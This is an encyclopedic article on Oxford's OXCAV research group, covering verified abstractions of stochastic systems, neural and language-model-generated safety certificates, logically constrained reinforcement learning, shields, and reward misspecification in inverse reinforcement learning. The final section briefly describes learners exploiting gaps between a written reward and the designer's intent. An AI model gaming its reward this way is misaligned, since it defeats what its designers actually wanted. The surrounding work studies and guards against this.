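# The Oxford Control and Verification Group (OXCAV) and certified safe learning systems

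## The group, its basic concepts, and guarantees from finite models

The Oxford Control and Verification Group (OXCAV) is a research group in the University of Oxford's Department of Computer Science, led by Alessandro Abate, Professor of Verification and Control. Its members develop methods for proving mathematical guarantees about controllers and learning systems, such as that a drone will reach its goal without a collision with probability at least 0.75. The work combines control theory, which designs rules for steering physical systems, with formal verification, which proves that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Every such proof depends on assumptions about the system, and much of the group's research is aimed at proofs that need weaker assumptions.

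### People and history

Abate trained as an electrical engineer. According to *Alessandro Abate*, a short biography from the IEEE Control Systems Society, he earned a degree from Padua in 2002 and a doctorate from Berkeley in 2007, and held a fellowship at the research institute SRI International while at Berkeley. He then did postdoctoral work in systems biology at Stanford and was an assistant professor at Delft from 2009 to mid-2013, before moving to Oxford. He already ran a research group on verification and control at Delft, so OXCAV's roots are older than his move.

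While at Berkeley, he co-wrote *Reachability Analysis of Controlled Discrete-Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2006), about systems that are partly random and partly controlled. OXCAV reports that the conference that published it gave it a "Test of Time" award in 2024.

OXCAV's *Current and Former Members*, a list from around the start of 2025, has 23 entries: Abate, six postdoctoral researchers and sixteen doctoral students, several of whom share a supervisor with another Oxford group. Former members mostly stayed in academia, including in posts at Imperial College London, Edinburgh, Birmingham and Eindhoven.

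The group's stated aims have shifted toward safe AI. Abate's older biography mentions energy systems and biological networks, whereas the University of Oxford's *Professor Alessandro Abate* lists safe AI first among his fields, ahead of control engineering. Recent work includes the certificate tool Fossil, Joar Skalse's research on wrong reward functions, and a project funded by the British agency ARIA. Much of this work still builds on the older mathematics.

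### Basic concepts

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a system by a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probability of each next state. For example, a crude MDP for a room that should stay within one degree of 20 °C has three states (cold, comfortable, hot) and two actions (heater on, heater off). With the heater off, a comfortable room might stay comfortable with probability 0.9 and turn cold with probability 0.1. A policy, such as "heat only when cold", is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each state.

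A specification is a precise statement of the behaviour the designer requires or forbids. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for requirements on behaviour over time. Its formulas combine labels on states with "and", "or" and "not", and with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". "Always comfortable" and "not hot until comfortable" are both LTL formulas. The second is a reach-avoid specification, a common type that requires the system to reach a goal without entering a forbidden state on the way.

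Once the policy is fixed, chance is the only remaining source of uncertainty, so the specification has a definite probability of being met. If the specification is to stay inside a safe set for a given number of steps, this probability is called the safety probability. For example, if a comfortable room stays comfortable with probability 0.9 at every step, its safety probability over ten steps is 0.9^10, or about 0.35.

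A stochastic hybrid system combines continuous quantities, discrete modes and randomness. A standard example is a heated room, where the temperature varies continuously and the heater is switched on or off. No algorithm can answer every verification question about such systems exactly. The group's oldest way of handling this is to build a formal abstraction, a simpler, usually finite model with a proven bound on how much it differs from the original.

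### Finite models with a known error

Let x be the room's deviation from 20 °C, and suppose that under a fixed policy the next deviation is 0.8x plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5. The safe set runs from −1 to 1, and the horizon is ten steps. *FAUST²* (Soudjani, Gevaerts and Abate, 2014) presented a tool that handles problems like this one in four stages.

The method first divides the safe set into cells and picks a representative point in each, with one extra absorbing state for everything outside. It then computes the probability of moving from each representative point to each cell in one step. Third, it solves the resulting finite model backwards. Every safe cell starts with the value 1, and each round replaces that value with the average of the values one step later, weighted by the transition probabilities. After ten rounds, a cell's value is the model's probability of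 staying safe when starting there. For a room that starts at exactly 20 °C, this probability is about 0.32.

The last stage bounds the error. Two points in the same cell have slightly different distributions over the next state, and the model ignores this. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change; here it limits how fast the probability density of the next state changes as the current state moves. The bound is then

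error ≤ steps × Lipschitz constant × length of the safe set × cell width.

For the room, the Lipschitz constant is about 0.774, so the error bound is 10 × 0.774 × 2 ≈ 15.5 times the cell width. With 100 cells the bound is 0.31, which is too large to be useful when the answer is 0.32. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 takes about 3,100 cells.

A computer can easily handle that many cells, but the count grows rapidly with dimension. In several dimensions, the bound uses the volume of the safe set instead of its length, and the diagonal of a cell instead of its width. Two such rooms with independent noise need about 49 million cells for the same error, and three need about 2.5 trillion. The bound also requires more cells when the noise is small, even though the room is then more predictable. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.05 makes the density so steep that one room needs about 310,000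 cells.

Adaptive partitions recover some of this. The worst-case slope applies only to some pairs of cells, so Soudjani and colleagues also let the tool use a separate constant for each pair, start from a coarse grid and split cells only where the local error is high. In the one-room example this reduces the number of cells from 3,100 to about 1,900, but it does not change how the count grows. The tool's own demonstrations were small. One modelled a single room with its cooling water (two variables) over three steps, at an error threshold of 0.5, and the other modelled two rooms (three variables) at a threshold of 12. An error threshold of 12 guarantees nothing, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The researchers chose it to keep the adaptive grid coarse enough to draw.

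*StocHy* (Cauchi, Degiorgio and Abate, 2019) reimplemented the method in a faster language and added a second method based on the interval MDP, in which each transition probability is known only to lie between two bounds. The tool computes the lowest and highest transition probability over all points of a cell, rather than using one representative point. In the room example, the chance of still being safe one step after starting in the cell between 0 and 0.1 lies between 0.952 and 0.955. The solver assumes the least favourable probabilities within the bounds at every step, so the result is a lower bound on the safety probability.

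For a model of a room's carbon dioxide level and temperature over 45 minutes, the older method with 576 cells gave an error bound of at least 1, which provides no information, while the interval method gave 0.236. With 4,225 cells, the older method's bound was 0.900 and the interval method's was 0.089. At that size, the interval method took 81 minutes on a laptop, compared with 55 for the older method.

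Cauchi and colleagues also report scaling to 12 continuous variables, with 8,190 states and a run of just under six hours. This result deserves less weight than it seems to, because the tiny reported errors (around 5 × 10⁻⁸ for 12 variables) are for a problem with an easy answer. The test computes the probability that the process stays in a box forever, which is exactly zero for any number of variables because Gaussian noise eventually pushes any such process out. The experiment shows that the software can build and solve a model of that size, with roughly two cells per axis, but not that so coarse a grid would give a useful bound on a problem with a less trivial answer.

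### When nobody knows the noise

Both tools need the noise distribution in advance, which engineers rarely have for a drone in gusty wind. *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise* (Badings, Abate and colleagues, 2021) uses samples of the noise instead. The paper won a distinguished-paper award at the AI conference AAAI in 2022.

They kept one strong assumption, that the dynamics are linear and known apart from the noise. Each action in their finite model targets the centre of a cell. The controller solves for the input that would put the system exactly there without noise, so the system lands at the centre plus the noise. They add each of 1,000 recorded noise samples to that centre, and the fraction of the resulting points that falls in a given cell estimates the probability of moving to that cell.

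Suppose 900 of the 1,000 land in the cell. The plain estimate is 0.9, but the true value could be somewhat lower, and a safety argument requires a bound on the difference. At 99% confidence, their main theorem gives an interval from roughly 0.85 to 0.94. This is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, a bound computed from samples that holds with a stated confidence.

The proof uses scenario theory, which studies how often a solution fitted to sampled constraints fails on a fresh sample. Here the fitted object is a scaled copy of the cell, just large enough to contain the samples. After the outermost 100 samples are discarded one by one, the copy fits inside the real cell, but after only 99 it still contains the cell. The cell's true probability therefore lies between those of the two copies, and the theory bounds both with binomial sums. The argument does not depend on the shape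 of the noise distribution. The interval is somewhat wider than a textbook binomial interval for the same data, which would run from about 0.87 to 0.92, because the theorem has to cover every possible count.

The method builds an interval MDP from these intervals. The model checker PRISM, a program that computes such probabilities, then finds the policy with the highest worst-case probability. If this guaranteed probability is below the target, the method doubles the number of samples and tries again.

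In the main experiment, a simulated drone with six state variables had to reach a goal within 64 steps under turbulence. The model had 25,515 cells and between 9 and 24 million transitions. With 3,200 samples, the guaranteed probability of success exceeded the 0.75 target. More tellingly, 10,000 simulations showed that an ordinary MDP built from the plain estimates had greatly overstated how well its policy would perform, while the interval model's guarantees held. Two further tests covered a two-zone building (35,721 cells) and a spacecraft rendezvous. On a separate building benchmark, the method took 3 to 9 seconds, compared with 45 minutes for StocHy, and gave broadly similar bounds.

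Two details weaken the formal claim, though not necessarily the simulations. First, the theorem applies to each transition separately. The experiments allowed each interval a 1% chance of error, so with millions of intervals, the theorem does not give 99% confidence in the whole model. Second, the method assigns probability zero to any cell that no sample hit, which the theorem does not justify. After 1,000 samples, its upper bound for an empty cell is still about 1.2%.

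### When nobody knows the dynamics either

The next papers dropped the assumption that the dynamics are known. *Data-driven abstractions via adaptive refinements and a Kantorovich metric* (2023), which Adrien Banse and Licio Romao led, builds a Markov chain (an MDP without actions) from observed outputs and looks for the most useful places to refine it. The Kantorovich metric measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one chain's behaviour into another's, so it indicates how much a finer partition changes the model. The paper assumes that each chain's transition probabilities are known exactly, as they would be after infinitely many samples, so it provides a method for choosing partitions but not yet a guarantee from finite data. *Data-driven memory-dependent abstractions of dynamical systems via a Cantor-Kantorovich metric* (2024) extended the idea to states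 that carry a memory of earlier outputs.

*Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) gave an algorithm with a guarantee from finite data, and Badings, Gracia and colleagues (2026) turned it into a tool in *DARSY*. DARSY needs a simulator that the user can reset to any state, and a Lipschitz constant, this time for the dynamics themselves, which bounds how far apart two nearby states can end up after one step under the same noise.

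In the room example the constant is 0.8. Say the simulator starts at 0.03, in the cell from 0 to 0.1, and lands at 0.50. Any other start in that cell is at most 0.07 away, so under the same noise it would have landed within 0.056 of 0.50, between 0.444 and 0.556. If this interval lies wholly inside a target cell, DARSY counts the sample towards both the lower and the upper bound for that cell. If the interval only overlaps the cell, the sample counts towards the upper bound alone. The Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard formula for binomial proportions, turns the two counts into probability bounds that hold for every point in the starting cell at once.

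The tool also fixes both weaknesses of the 2021 method. It divides the permitted chance of error by the number of intervals, so the stated confidence applies to all of them together. It also samples in two batches, using the first to pick out the cells that the system is likely to reach and the second to estimate their probabilities. Anything that lands elsewhere counts as a failure. The result can be too pessimistic, but, rounding errors aside, it can be too optimistic only if the samples were unrepresentative by chance.

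DARSY accepts specifications from a fragment of LTL whose formulas, when true, can be confirmed after finitely many steps. The fragment can express "reach A, then B, and avoid C" but not "keep returning to A forever". The standard pendulum example uses a grid of 200 by 200 cells with three possible inputs, giving 120,000 combinations of cell and input to sample.

The method no longer needs equations or a noise distribution, but it does need a correct Lipschitz constant. Finitely many samples cannot supply one without further assumptions, because a function may change abruptly between the sampled points. Badings and colleagues suggest obtaining the constant from expert knowledge, worst-case reasoning over a family of models, or estimates from data under extra smoothness conditions. If the constant is too small, the intervals around the samples are also too small, and the final bound may be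 false without any sign of this in the output. The guarantee also applies to the system that produced the samples, so if that was a simulator, the proof covers the real machine only as far as the simulator matches it.

Dimension remains the other limit. In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026) address it by estimating each coordinate's transitions separately. On a four-dimensional grid with 20 cells per axis, an ordinary interval MDP may need bounds for 160,000 destinations from each cell and action, while the factored version needs 80. Across five test systems, guaranteed probabilities rose by up to 25 percentage points and memory use fell by a factor of up to 23. The saving requires the noise in each coordinate to be independent of the noise in the others. A gust that pushes a drone sideways and downwards at once would violate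 this condition unless a change of coordinates separates the two effects. The saving also applies only to destinations, so the model still has 160,000 starting cells, and that number grows with dimension as before.

### Long horizons

All these methods work backwards one step at a time, and small losses at each step add up. In the room example, 3,100 cells give an error of 0.01 over ten steps but an error of 1 over a thousand, at which point the bound is uninformative. Nazeri and colleagues also object to methods that accumulate approximation error over time, and give this as a reason to put the uncertainty into the transition probabilities instead.

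Interval MDPs can handle unlimited horizons, but their guarantees can still become too loose over long ones. Suppose a system stays safe with probability 0.9999 per step, but the data support only a lower bound of 0.995. Over a thousand steps, the true safety probability is about 0.90, while the guaranteed lower bound is below 0.01, which is correct but too low to be useful. More samples or finer cells would tighten the bound, with the drawbacks already described.

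Romao, Hota and Abate (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimal and Safe Control of Stochastic Systems*, represented the uncertainty differently, using a kernel, which is a function that scores how similar two points are. A kernel can represent a whole probability distribution as a single point in a space of functions, called its kernel mean embedding, where the distance between two distributions can be measured. The method estimates the embedding of the next state from observed transitions, giving more weight to samples whose state and action resemble the current ones. It then plans for the worst distribution within distance ε of this estimate. For a value function V, this worst case is the weighted average of V over the observed next states minus ε times the norm of V, a measure of its size and roughness.

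The test was a thermostat that had to keep a room between 19 and 22 °C for 90 minutes, with 7,000 observed transitions and a grid of 35 points. The computed safety probability fell as ε grew, as expected. But the experiment tries several values of ε instead of deriving from the data a radius that contains the true distribution with a stated confidence, so the results have no PAC guarantee of the kind DARSY gives.

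The method still has the long-horizon problem, since it subtracts its penalty again at every backward step. The obvious remedy is to compose the embeddings so that one object describes many steps, which Romao and colleagues list as future work. *Data-Driven Control via Conditional Mean Embeddings* (2025) has since combined the embeddings with finite MDPs whose transition probabilities are uncertain instead.

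## Neural certificates and reinforcement learning under logical constraints

A certificate is a function whose checkable properties prove that a system meets a specification. Certificates avoid the long-horizon problem because the proof doesn't step through time. If a few inequalities hold at every state, the conclusion holds forever. Finding such a function is hard, and so is checking the inequalities at infinitely many states.

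### Lyapunov and barrier functions

The oldest certificates are Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system is stable, meaning it returns to its resting point if it starts nearby. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, give three conditions for such a function V. It must be zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else in the region of interest, and decreasing along every trajectory except at the resting point. V behaves like energy that the system keeps losing until it comes to rest. Checking that V decreases doesn't require solving the equations of motion, because the chain rule gives V's rate of change directly from them.

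A barrier function B proves that a system is safe if B is at most zero at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and decreasing along the system's trajectories wherever it equals zero. To reach an unsafe state, a trajectory would have to cross the surface B = 0 while B was increasing, which the third condition rules out.

Both definitions assume exact differential equations without noise. For random systems, the corresponding certificate is a supermartingale, whose expected next value never exceeds its current value.

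### How Fossil finds a certificate

To find these functions, Fossil, the group's certificate tool, first trains a small neural network to satisfy the conditions on a finite sample of points. It then looks for a point that violates the conditions, using an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that determines whether any choice of numbers makes a formula true. If the solver finds such a point, Fossil adds it to the sample and trains the network again. If the solver proves that no such point exists, the network is a valid certificate, so poor training can slow the search but cannot produce a false proof.

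Take the system x' = −x + 2y, y' = −y, which rests at the origin, and suppose the network's first candidate is V = x² + y². Its derivative along trajectories is

2x(−x + 2y) + 2y(−y) = −2(x − y)².

This derivative is never positive, but it is zero on the whole line x = y, so the third condition fails. The solver can return (1, 1) as a counterexample. A thousand random training points would almost certainly all miss the problem, because the derivative is negative everywhere off that line.

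The next candidates have the form x² + cy². At the new training point, (1, 1), their derivative is 2 − 2c, so c must be greater than 1. With c = 2, the derivative becomes −2(x − y)² − 2y², which is zero only at the origin. The solver finds no violation, and the loop ends.

The repaired function also yields a barrier, B = x² + 2y² − 4. B is at most −2 for starting states within distance 1 of the origin, is at least 5 where x is 3 or more, and decreases along trajectories wherever it is zero. So no trajectory that starts within distance 1 of the origin reaches x = 3.

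One counterexample was enough here. Harder problems need many rounds, and the loop may never finish.

The first version of Fossil handled only stability and safety. *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) added five combined properties, such as reaching a goal while avoiding an unsafe set and then staying near the goal. It also added support for stability and safety in discrete-time models, and the ability to train a controller alongside the certificate. In one case study, the tool took 50 seconds to find a controller for an inverted pendulum and prove that the pendulum reaches a small target box, remains close to it and never leaves a larger safe box.

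On an older barrier benchmark, the success rate over ten random starts rose from 10% to 100%, and the mean time of successful runs fell from 100 seconds to 7. Across 17 further benchmarks, Fossil 2.0 succeeded in all ten runs on twelve, in nine runs on four, and in seven runs on one. Mean times ranged from 0.2 to 124 seconds. The slowest and least reliable benchmark had eight state variables, while the others had at most three. The solver accounted for about three quarters of that benchmark's running time.

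### Checking larger networks

An exact solver works with the full nonlinear formula, and every neuron adds a term to it, so running time rises steeply with network size and the number of state variables. Fossil's benchmark certificates had at most 16 neurons per layer. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) replace the exact formula with linear bounds in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*. Their certificates are control barrier functions, which prove that at every state in a safe region, some permitted input keeps the system in that region.

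For example, the activation function tanh(x) lies between 0.76x and x for inputs between 0 and 1, and between 0.996x and x for inputs between 0 and 0.1, so smaller regions give tighter bounds. The method passes such bounds through the layers to get linear bounds on the network's output. The paper's main technical step is to do the same for the network's gradient, which the "decreasing" condition depends on. With linear bounds on the equations of motion as well, the whole condition becomes linear. Its worst case over a triangular region (or the higher-dimensional equivalent) then lies at a corner, so the method only has to check the corners. If the bounds are too loose to decide, it splits the region and tries again. A region that passes also satisfies the exact condition, because the bounds are conservative.

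Vertovec and colleagues compared their method with dReal, one of the solvers that Fossil uses, on the same networks. With two layers of 64 neurons, their method took 1.7 seconds on one system and 5.8 on another, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. With layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, their method took 145 seconds and dReal ran out of time.

The speed-ups exceed 300 times on an old graphics card, but they mostly address the size of the network. The method still divides the state space into regions, as the finite models did, and the hardest test needed about three million regions and 36 minutes for a network with two layers of 64 neurons.

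In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025), Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu of the Institute of Science and Technology Austria check the certificate while the system runs, and only over the states it could reach in the near future. The computation needed to check along one path does not grow exponentially with dimension, as it does for a grid over the whole state space. The method warns the operator before trouble occurs but provides no proof before deployment, so the system also needs a fail-safe that works within the warning time.

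### Language models as a source of candidates

The loop also works with candidates other than neural networks. For example, a language model can write a formula, and the model does not have to be reliable because the solver checks the formula.

Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025), in *BarrierBench*, tested this on 100 systems with one to eight variables, 68 of which also needed a controller. Their framework retrieves a similar solved problem, asks the language model to propose a barrier, tests the barrier on 5,000 sampled points, then passes it to an SMT solver and returns any failures to the model. With Claude Sonnet 4, the framework solved 90 systems and a single prompt solved 41. With GPT-4o, they solved 46 and 17. Both models are now old, so the single-prompt results probably understate what current models can do. *BarrierBench* does not compare the framework with Fossil, so it does not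 show whether either is better. The verifier also sometimes replaces functions such as sine with polynomial approximations, which weakens the proof unless someone bounds the approximation error.

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), with Abate as one of its two senior authors, does make the comparison. Its system splits each candidate's conditions into separate proof obligations. SMT solvers handle most of these. A language model writes and repairs proofs for the rest in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof.

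In one worked example, solvers proved three of a barrier's four obligations. The fourth contained a cosine over an unbounded plane, and the only applicable solver hit its 30-second limit. The model's third attempt at proving this obligation in Lean succeeded.

Fossil 2.0 supports 49 of the systems in the new benchmark. With a limit of 40 minutes per system for both tools, Fossil verified 8 of these and LLM2Cert verified 38. LLM2Cert's certificates had to hold with no numerical tolerance and no excluded zone around the origin, and only 5 of Fossil's 8 certificates passed a recheck under that standard. On the 8 systems suited to the linear-bound method, that method verified 4 and LLM2Cert verified 7.

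Language models outperform Fossil here by a wide margin. The exact ratio is less reliable, because Fossil succeeded on close to 100% of its own small benchmarks, so the results must depend heavily on the choice of systems. This benchmark deliberately includes high-dimensional and strongly nonlinear cases that older test sets left out. LLM2Cert verified 81 of its 105 systems. It verified 57 with only solvers and 60 with only Lean, so much of the gain comes from combining the two checkers.

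### Rewards from a logical formula

Every certificate described so far requires the system's equations. Reinforcement learning works without them. The learner tries actions, observes what happens and gradually favours those that lead to more reward. Someone still has to write a reward that expresses the task, which is easy to get wrong for a requirement such as "visit the depot, then the dock, and never touch the stairs".

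*Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2018) generates the reward from an LTL formula. The method first translates the formula into an automaton, a finite machine that reads the labels of the states visited and tracks progress. For the depot task, the automaton needs four states: nothing done, depot visited, finished and failed.

The second step pairs each state of the MDP with a state of the automaton. The pairing supplies memory. A robot at the dock should behave differently depending on whether it has already visited the depot, and the robot's position alone does not reveal this. Finally, the method pays a reward when the automaton makes an accepting transition, and nothing otherwise. Ordinary Q-learning then runs on the pairs. It keeps a score Q(s, a) for each state and action, and after each step moves the score toward

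reward + γ × (best score available in the next state),

where the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The update never uses the transition probabilities.

The automaton is a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which accepts a run if the run keeps returning to accepting states forever. The method can therefore handle all of LTL, including "keep returning to A", which the DARSY tool cannot express. The more common Rabin automata can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Limit-deterministic Büchi automata are only exponential for part of LTL, and about the same size as Rabin automata for the rest.

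Hasanbeig and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds a policy that satisfies the formula if one exists, where "satisfies" only means with probability above zero. They also prove the stronger result that maximising reward maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. This assumes a finite MDP and enough exploration for Q-learning to converge, which in the standard theory means trying every action in every state again and again.

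It also needs a discount factor close enough to 1. Suppose a direct route reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails permanently, while a detour takes 20 steps and always succeeds. With γ = 0.99, the direct route scores 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.89 and the detour 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, so the learner chooses the riskier route. With γ = 0.999, the detour scores higher, at 0.98 to 0.90. The right value depends on the MDP, which is unknown in advance.

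In numerical examples, the method needed about a tenth as many iterations as existing approaches because the automaton guides exploration toward states relevant to the formula.

### Limiting risk during training

A learner that converges to a safe policy may still take many unsafe actions during training. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, by the same three researchers, addresses this problem and is one of the papers behind the group's software tool *LCRL* (2022). The cautious version adds a safety layer that keeps the learner away from actions it currently estimates to be too dangerous. This protection depends on the accuracy of those estimates, which are poorest at the start of training.

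*SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) starts from a policy that is already safe and limits how far a new one may depart from it. It first measures the safe policy's risk. If N independent episodes pass without a violation, scenario theory bounds the chance of a violation in the next episode by ε, with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N. Showing that the risk is at most 0.1% with 99% confidence takes about 4,600 violation-free episodes.

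The second step bounds the new policy's risk before anyone runs it. Suppose that in every state, the new policy is at most α times as likely as the old one to choose any given action. Over T steps, any particular sequence of events is then at most α^T times as likely as before, and that includes every sequence that ends in a violation. Hence

new risk ≤ old risk × α^T.

With a ratio of 1.02 per step, the factor over 100 steps is 1.02¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7.2, so a risk of 0.1% becomes at most about 0.7%. After about 350 steps, the bound passes 100% and provides no information. Cloete and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the bound for short episodes.

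The ratio also tightly restricts how far the new policy can depart from the old one. At 1.02, the new policy can choose an action at most 51% of the time if the old policy chose it half the time, and it can never choose an action that the old policy never chose. Projected PPO, a training method, enforces this limit by replacing the updated policy at each step with the nearest one that satisfies it. The bound therefore holds during training as well as afterwards, provided that the environment and the distribution of starting states match those in the original test episodes.

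### Shields

A shield overrides or restricts a learner's actions whenever they would make the risk too high. It lets the learner depart much further from any known policy, but it needs some knowledge of the environment. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) obtain that knowledge from samples in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their co-authors include Abate and Francesco Fabiano, also at Oxford, and Francesco Belardinelli of Imperial College London.

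Their method samples every action in every state of a simulator and computes an interval for each transition probability with the Clopper-Pearson formula, which DARSY also uses. For each state, it then calculates the lowest worst-case risk of violation that a policy can guarantee. The learner starts with a risk budget, and each choice must keep the expected risk at the next state within the remaining budget.

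Suppose the remaining risk budget is 5%, and an action leads either to a corridor, where the guaranteed risk is 1%, or to a ledge, where it is 30%. If the probability of reaching the ledge is 0.1, the expected risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%, which is within budget. But if the data only show that this probability is between 0.05 and 0.2, the worst-case expected risk is 6.8%. The shield then prevents the learner from always choosing the action, though the learner may still choose it occasionally if safer actions bring the average risk below 5%.

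Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits meets the safety threshold, at the confidence level of the intervals. They also prove that, under further conditions, the shield is close to the least restrictive one possible. The specification must be a safety property, whose violations show up after finitely many steps, and the part of the environment relevant to safety must have finitely many states. The user must also know either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability for any transition that is. This knowledge accounts for transitions that never appeared in the samples, which the 2021 drone method did not cover.

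They ran two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and the game Pacman, with from 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action. Their shields met the threshold throughout, whereas a shield built from plain estimates often failed at small and moderate sample sizes. With too few samples, the intervals in one Pacman variant were so wide that no shield could meet the threshold. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, repeated over three random seeds, which is too few to measure small risks precisely, so the proof is stronger evidence than the test. The safety guarantee during learning also starts only after the sampling phase, which requires trying the dangerous actions in the simulator too.

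*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) comes from Imperial, outside OXCAV. It trains two policies at once, one for the task and a backup trained only to avoid violations. The task policy's action goes ahead only if the backup could still keep the risk below a small allowance for that step; otherwise the backup takes over. The allowances add up to the total permitted risk, so a limit of 1% over 100 steps leaves 0.01% per step. The guarantee depends on how much the user knows. With exact transition probabilities, the learner is safe from the first step, provided that the backup policy is safe enough at the start. With probabilities estimated from data, the guarantee is statistical. With no model, the learner has to estimate the risks directly, and the guarantee is that these estimates converge, so it does not cover the early part of training.

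## Errors in the reward function: inverse reinforcement learning and Goodhart's law

Every guarantee described so far covers only the objective that somebody wrote down. A shield can be correctly proven to keep a robot off the stairs with near certainty, and the robot can still break a glass door that nobody mentioned. An LTL formula can be wrong in this way, and so can a numerical reward. Rewards carry an extra risk, because a learner searches for whatever scores highest and so tends to find cases where the reward doesn't match the designer's intention.

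Joar Skalse, also a co-author of the 2024 position paper on guaranteed safe AI, has studied this problem with Abate in a series of papers. Most concern inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour so that nobody has to write one by hand.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

A reward function is partially identifiable if several different rewards fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity each kind of data leaves. One cause is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state s, and replace the reward R for a step from s to s' with

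R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor.

For example, take two states, A and B, and an agent that can stay or move at each step. The original reward pays 1 for every step that ends in B, and the discount is 0.9. With Φ(A) = 0, two choices of Φ(B) give these rewards:

| Step | Original | Φ(B) = 10 | Φ(B) = 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 1 | 10 | 181 |
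| B to B | 1 | 0 | −19 |
| B to A | 0 | −10 | −200 |

An agent that starts in A, moves to B and stays there collects a discounted total of 10 under all three columns, even though they look like different tasks. An agent that moves back and forth between the two states forever collects about 5.3 under each. Along any path, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can change.

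Random outcomes add another ambiguity. If an action has two equally likely outcomes, a reward of 1 for either has the same expected value as a reward of 2 for one and 0 for the other. Skalse and colleagues call such a change in rewards S'-redistribution.

How much more remains hidden depends on the demonstrator. IRL algorithms usually assume one of three models:

- An optimal demonstrator always takes a best action.
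- A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ). Q is the expected total reward if the demonstrator takes that action and acts optimally afterwards, and β sets how strongly better actions dominate. With β = 1 and two actions whose values differ by 1, the better one gets 73%.
- A maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus, with weight α, for keeping its choices random.

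For Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy demonstrators, shaping and redistribution are the only ambiguities in the reward. They are harmless while the environment stays the same, since neither changes how any two policies compare. An optimal demonstrator's behaviour gives less information about the reward. For example, someone who always goes to B and stays there would do the same if the reward at B were 100 instead of 1. This behaviour is enough to compute an optimal policy, but it may not be enough to rank the imperfect policies that real training produces.

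The paper also covers human comparisons between pairs of behaviours. Surprisingly, a labeller who makes mistakes can reveal more than a perfect one, provided that the mistakes follow the Boltzmann pattern, because the error rate shows how close two options are in value. A perfect labeller reveals only a ranking. Knowing that someone ranks three outcomes as best, middling and worst doesn't show whether they would take the middling one over a coin flip between the other two, and planning in a random environment requires that information.

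The ambiguity becomes a problem when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can have any expected value. A reward learned in a simulator therefore comes with no guarantee on a machine that behaves slightly differently, unless something else narrows down the candidate rewards.

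### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

All of this assumes that the algorithm has the right model of the demonstrator, but people are neither optimal nor exactly Boltzmann-rational. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) examined which errors each model is robust to.

The assumed model f and the true model g are functions that each turn a reward into a policy. If the true reward is R*, the algorithm observes g(R*) and infers a reward R' for which f(R') = g(R*). The model f is robust to misspecification with g if every such R' is equivalent to R*. Skalse and Abate used two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies identically, which happens exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive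 constant.

| Assumed model | Errors tolerated, same optimal policies | Errors tolerated, same ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | None | None (ranking not recoverable even if the model is right) |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any demonstrator that tries every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Wrong α only |

The Boltzmann entry under the weaker standard is the most encouraging result here. A commuter who takes the best route 60% of the time still gives usable data, even if nobody understands why they take other routes the rest of the time. But an algorithm with this model will misread systematic mistakes. If a smoker who wants to quit smokes on most occasions, the algorithm will infer that the smoker wants to smoke.

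None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even under the weaker standard. The discount result is more troubling because researchers often choose that number fairly arbitrarily. Skalse and Abate added, however, that if the assumed values were close to the true ones, the learned reward would presumably behave similarly to the real one. Checking this required a way to measure the difference between two rewards.

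### A distance between rewards

Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't work. R and 100R rank all policies identically but can be far apart, while 0.001R and −0.001R are close together and rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, with Abate as the last author, proposed a family of measures that standardise the rewards before comparing them. In the version that Skalse and Abate later used, the calculation has three steps:

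1. Among all rewards that differ from the given one only by shaping and redistribution, take the smallest.
2. Scale it to length 1.
3. Take half the ordinary distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. If the angle between the standardised rewards is θ, the distance is sin(θ/2), so a distance of 0.5 means an angle of 60°.

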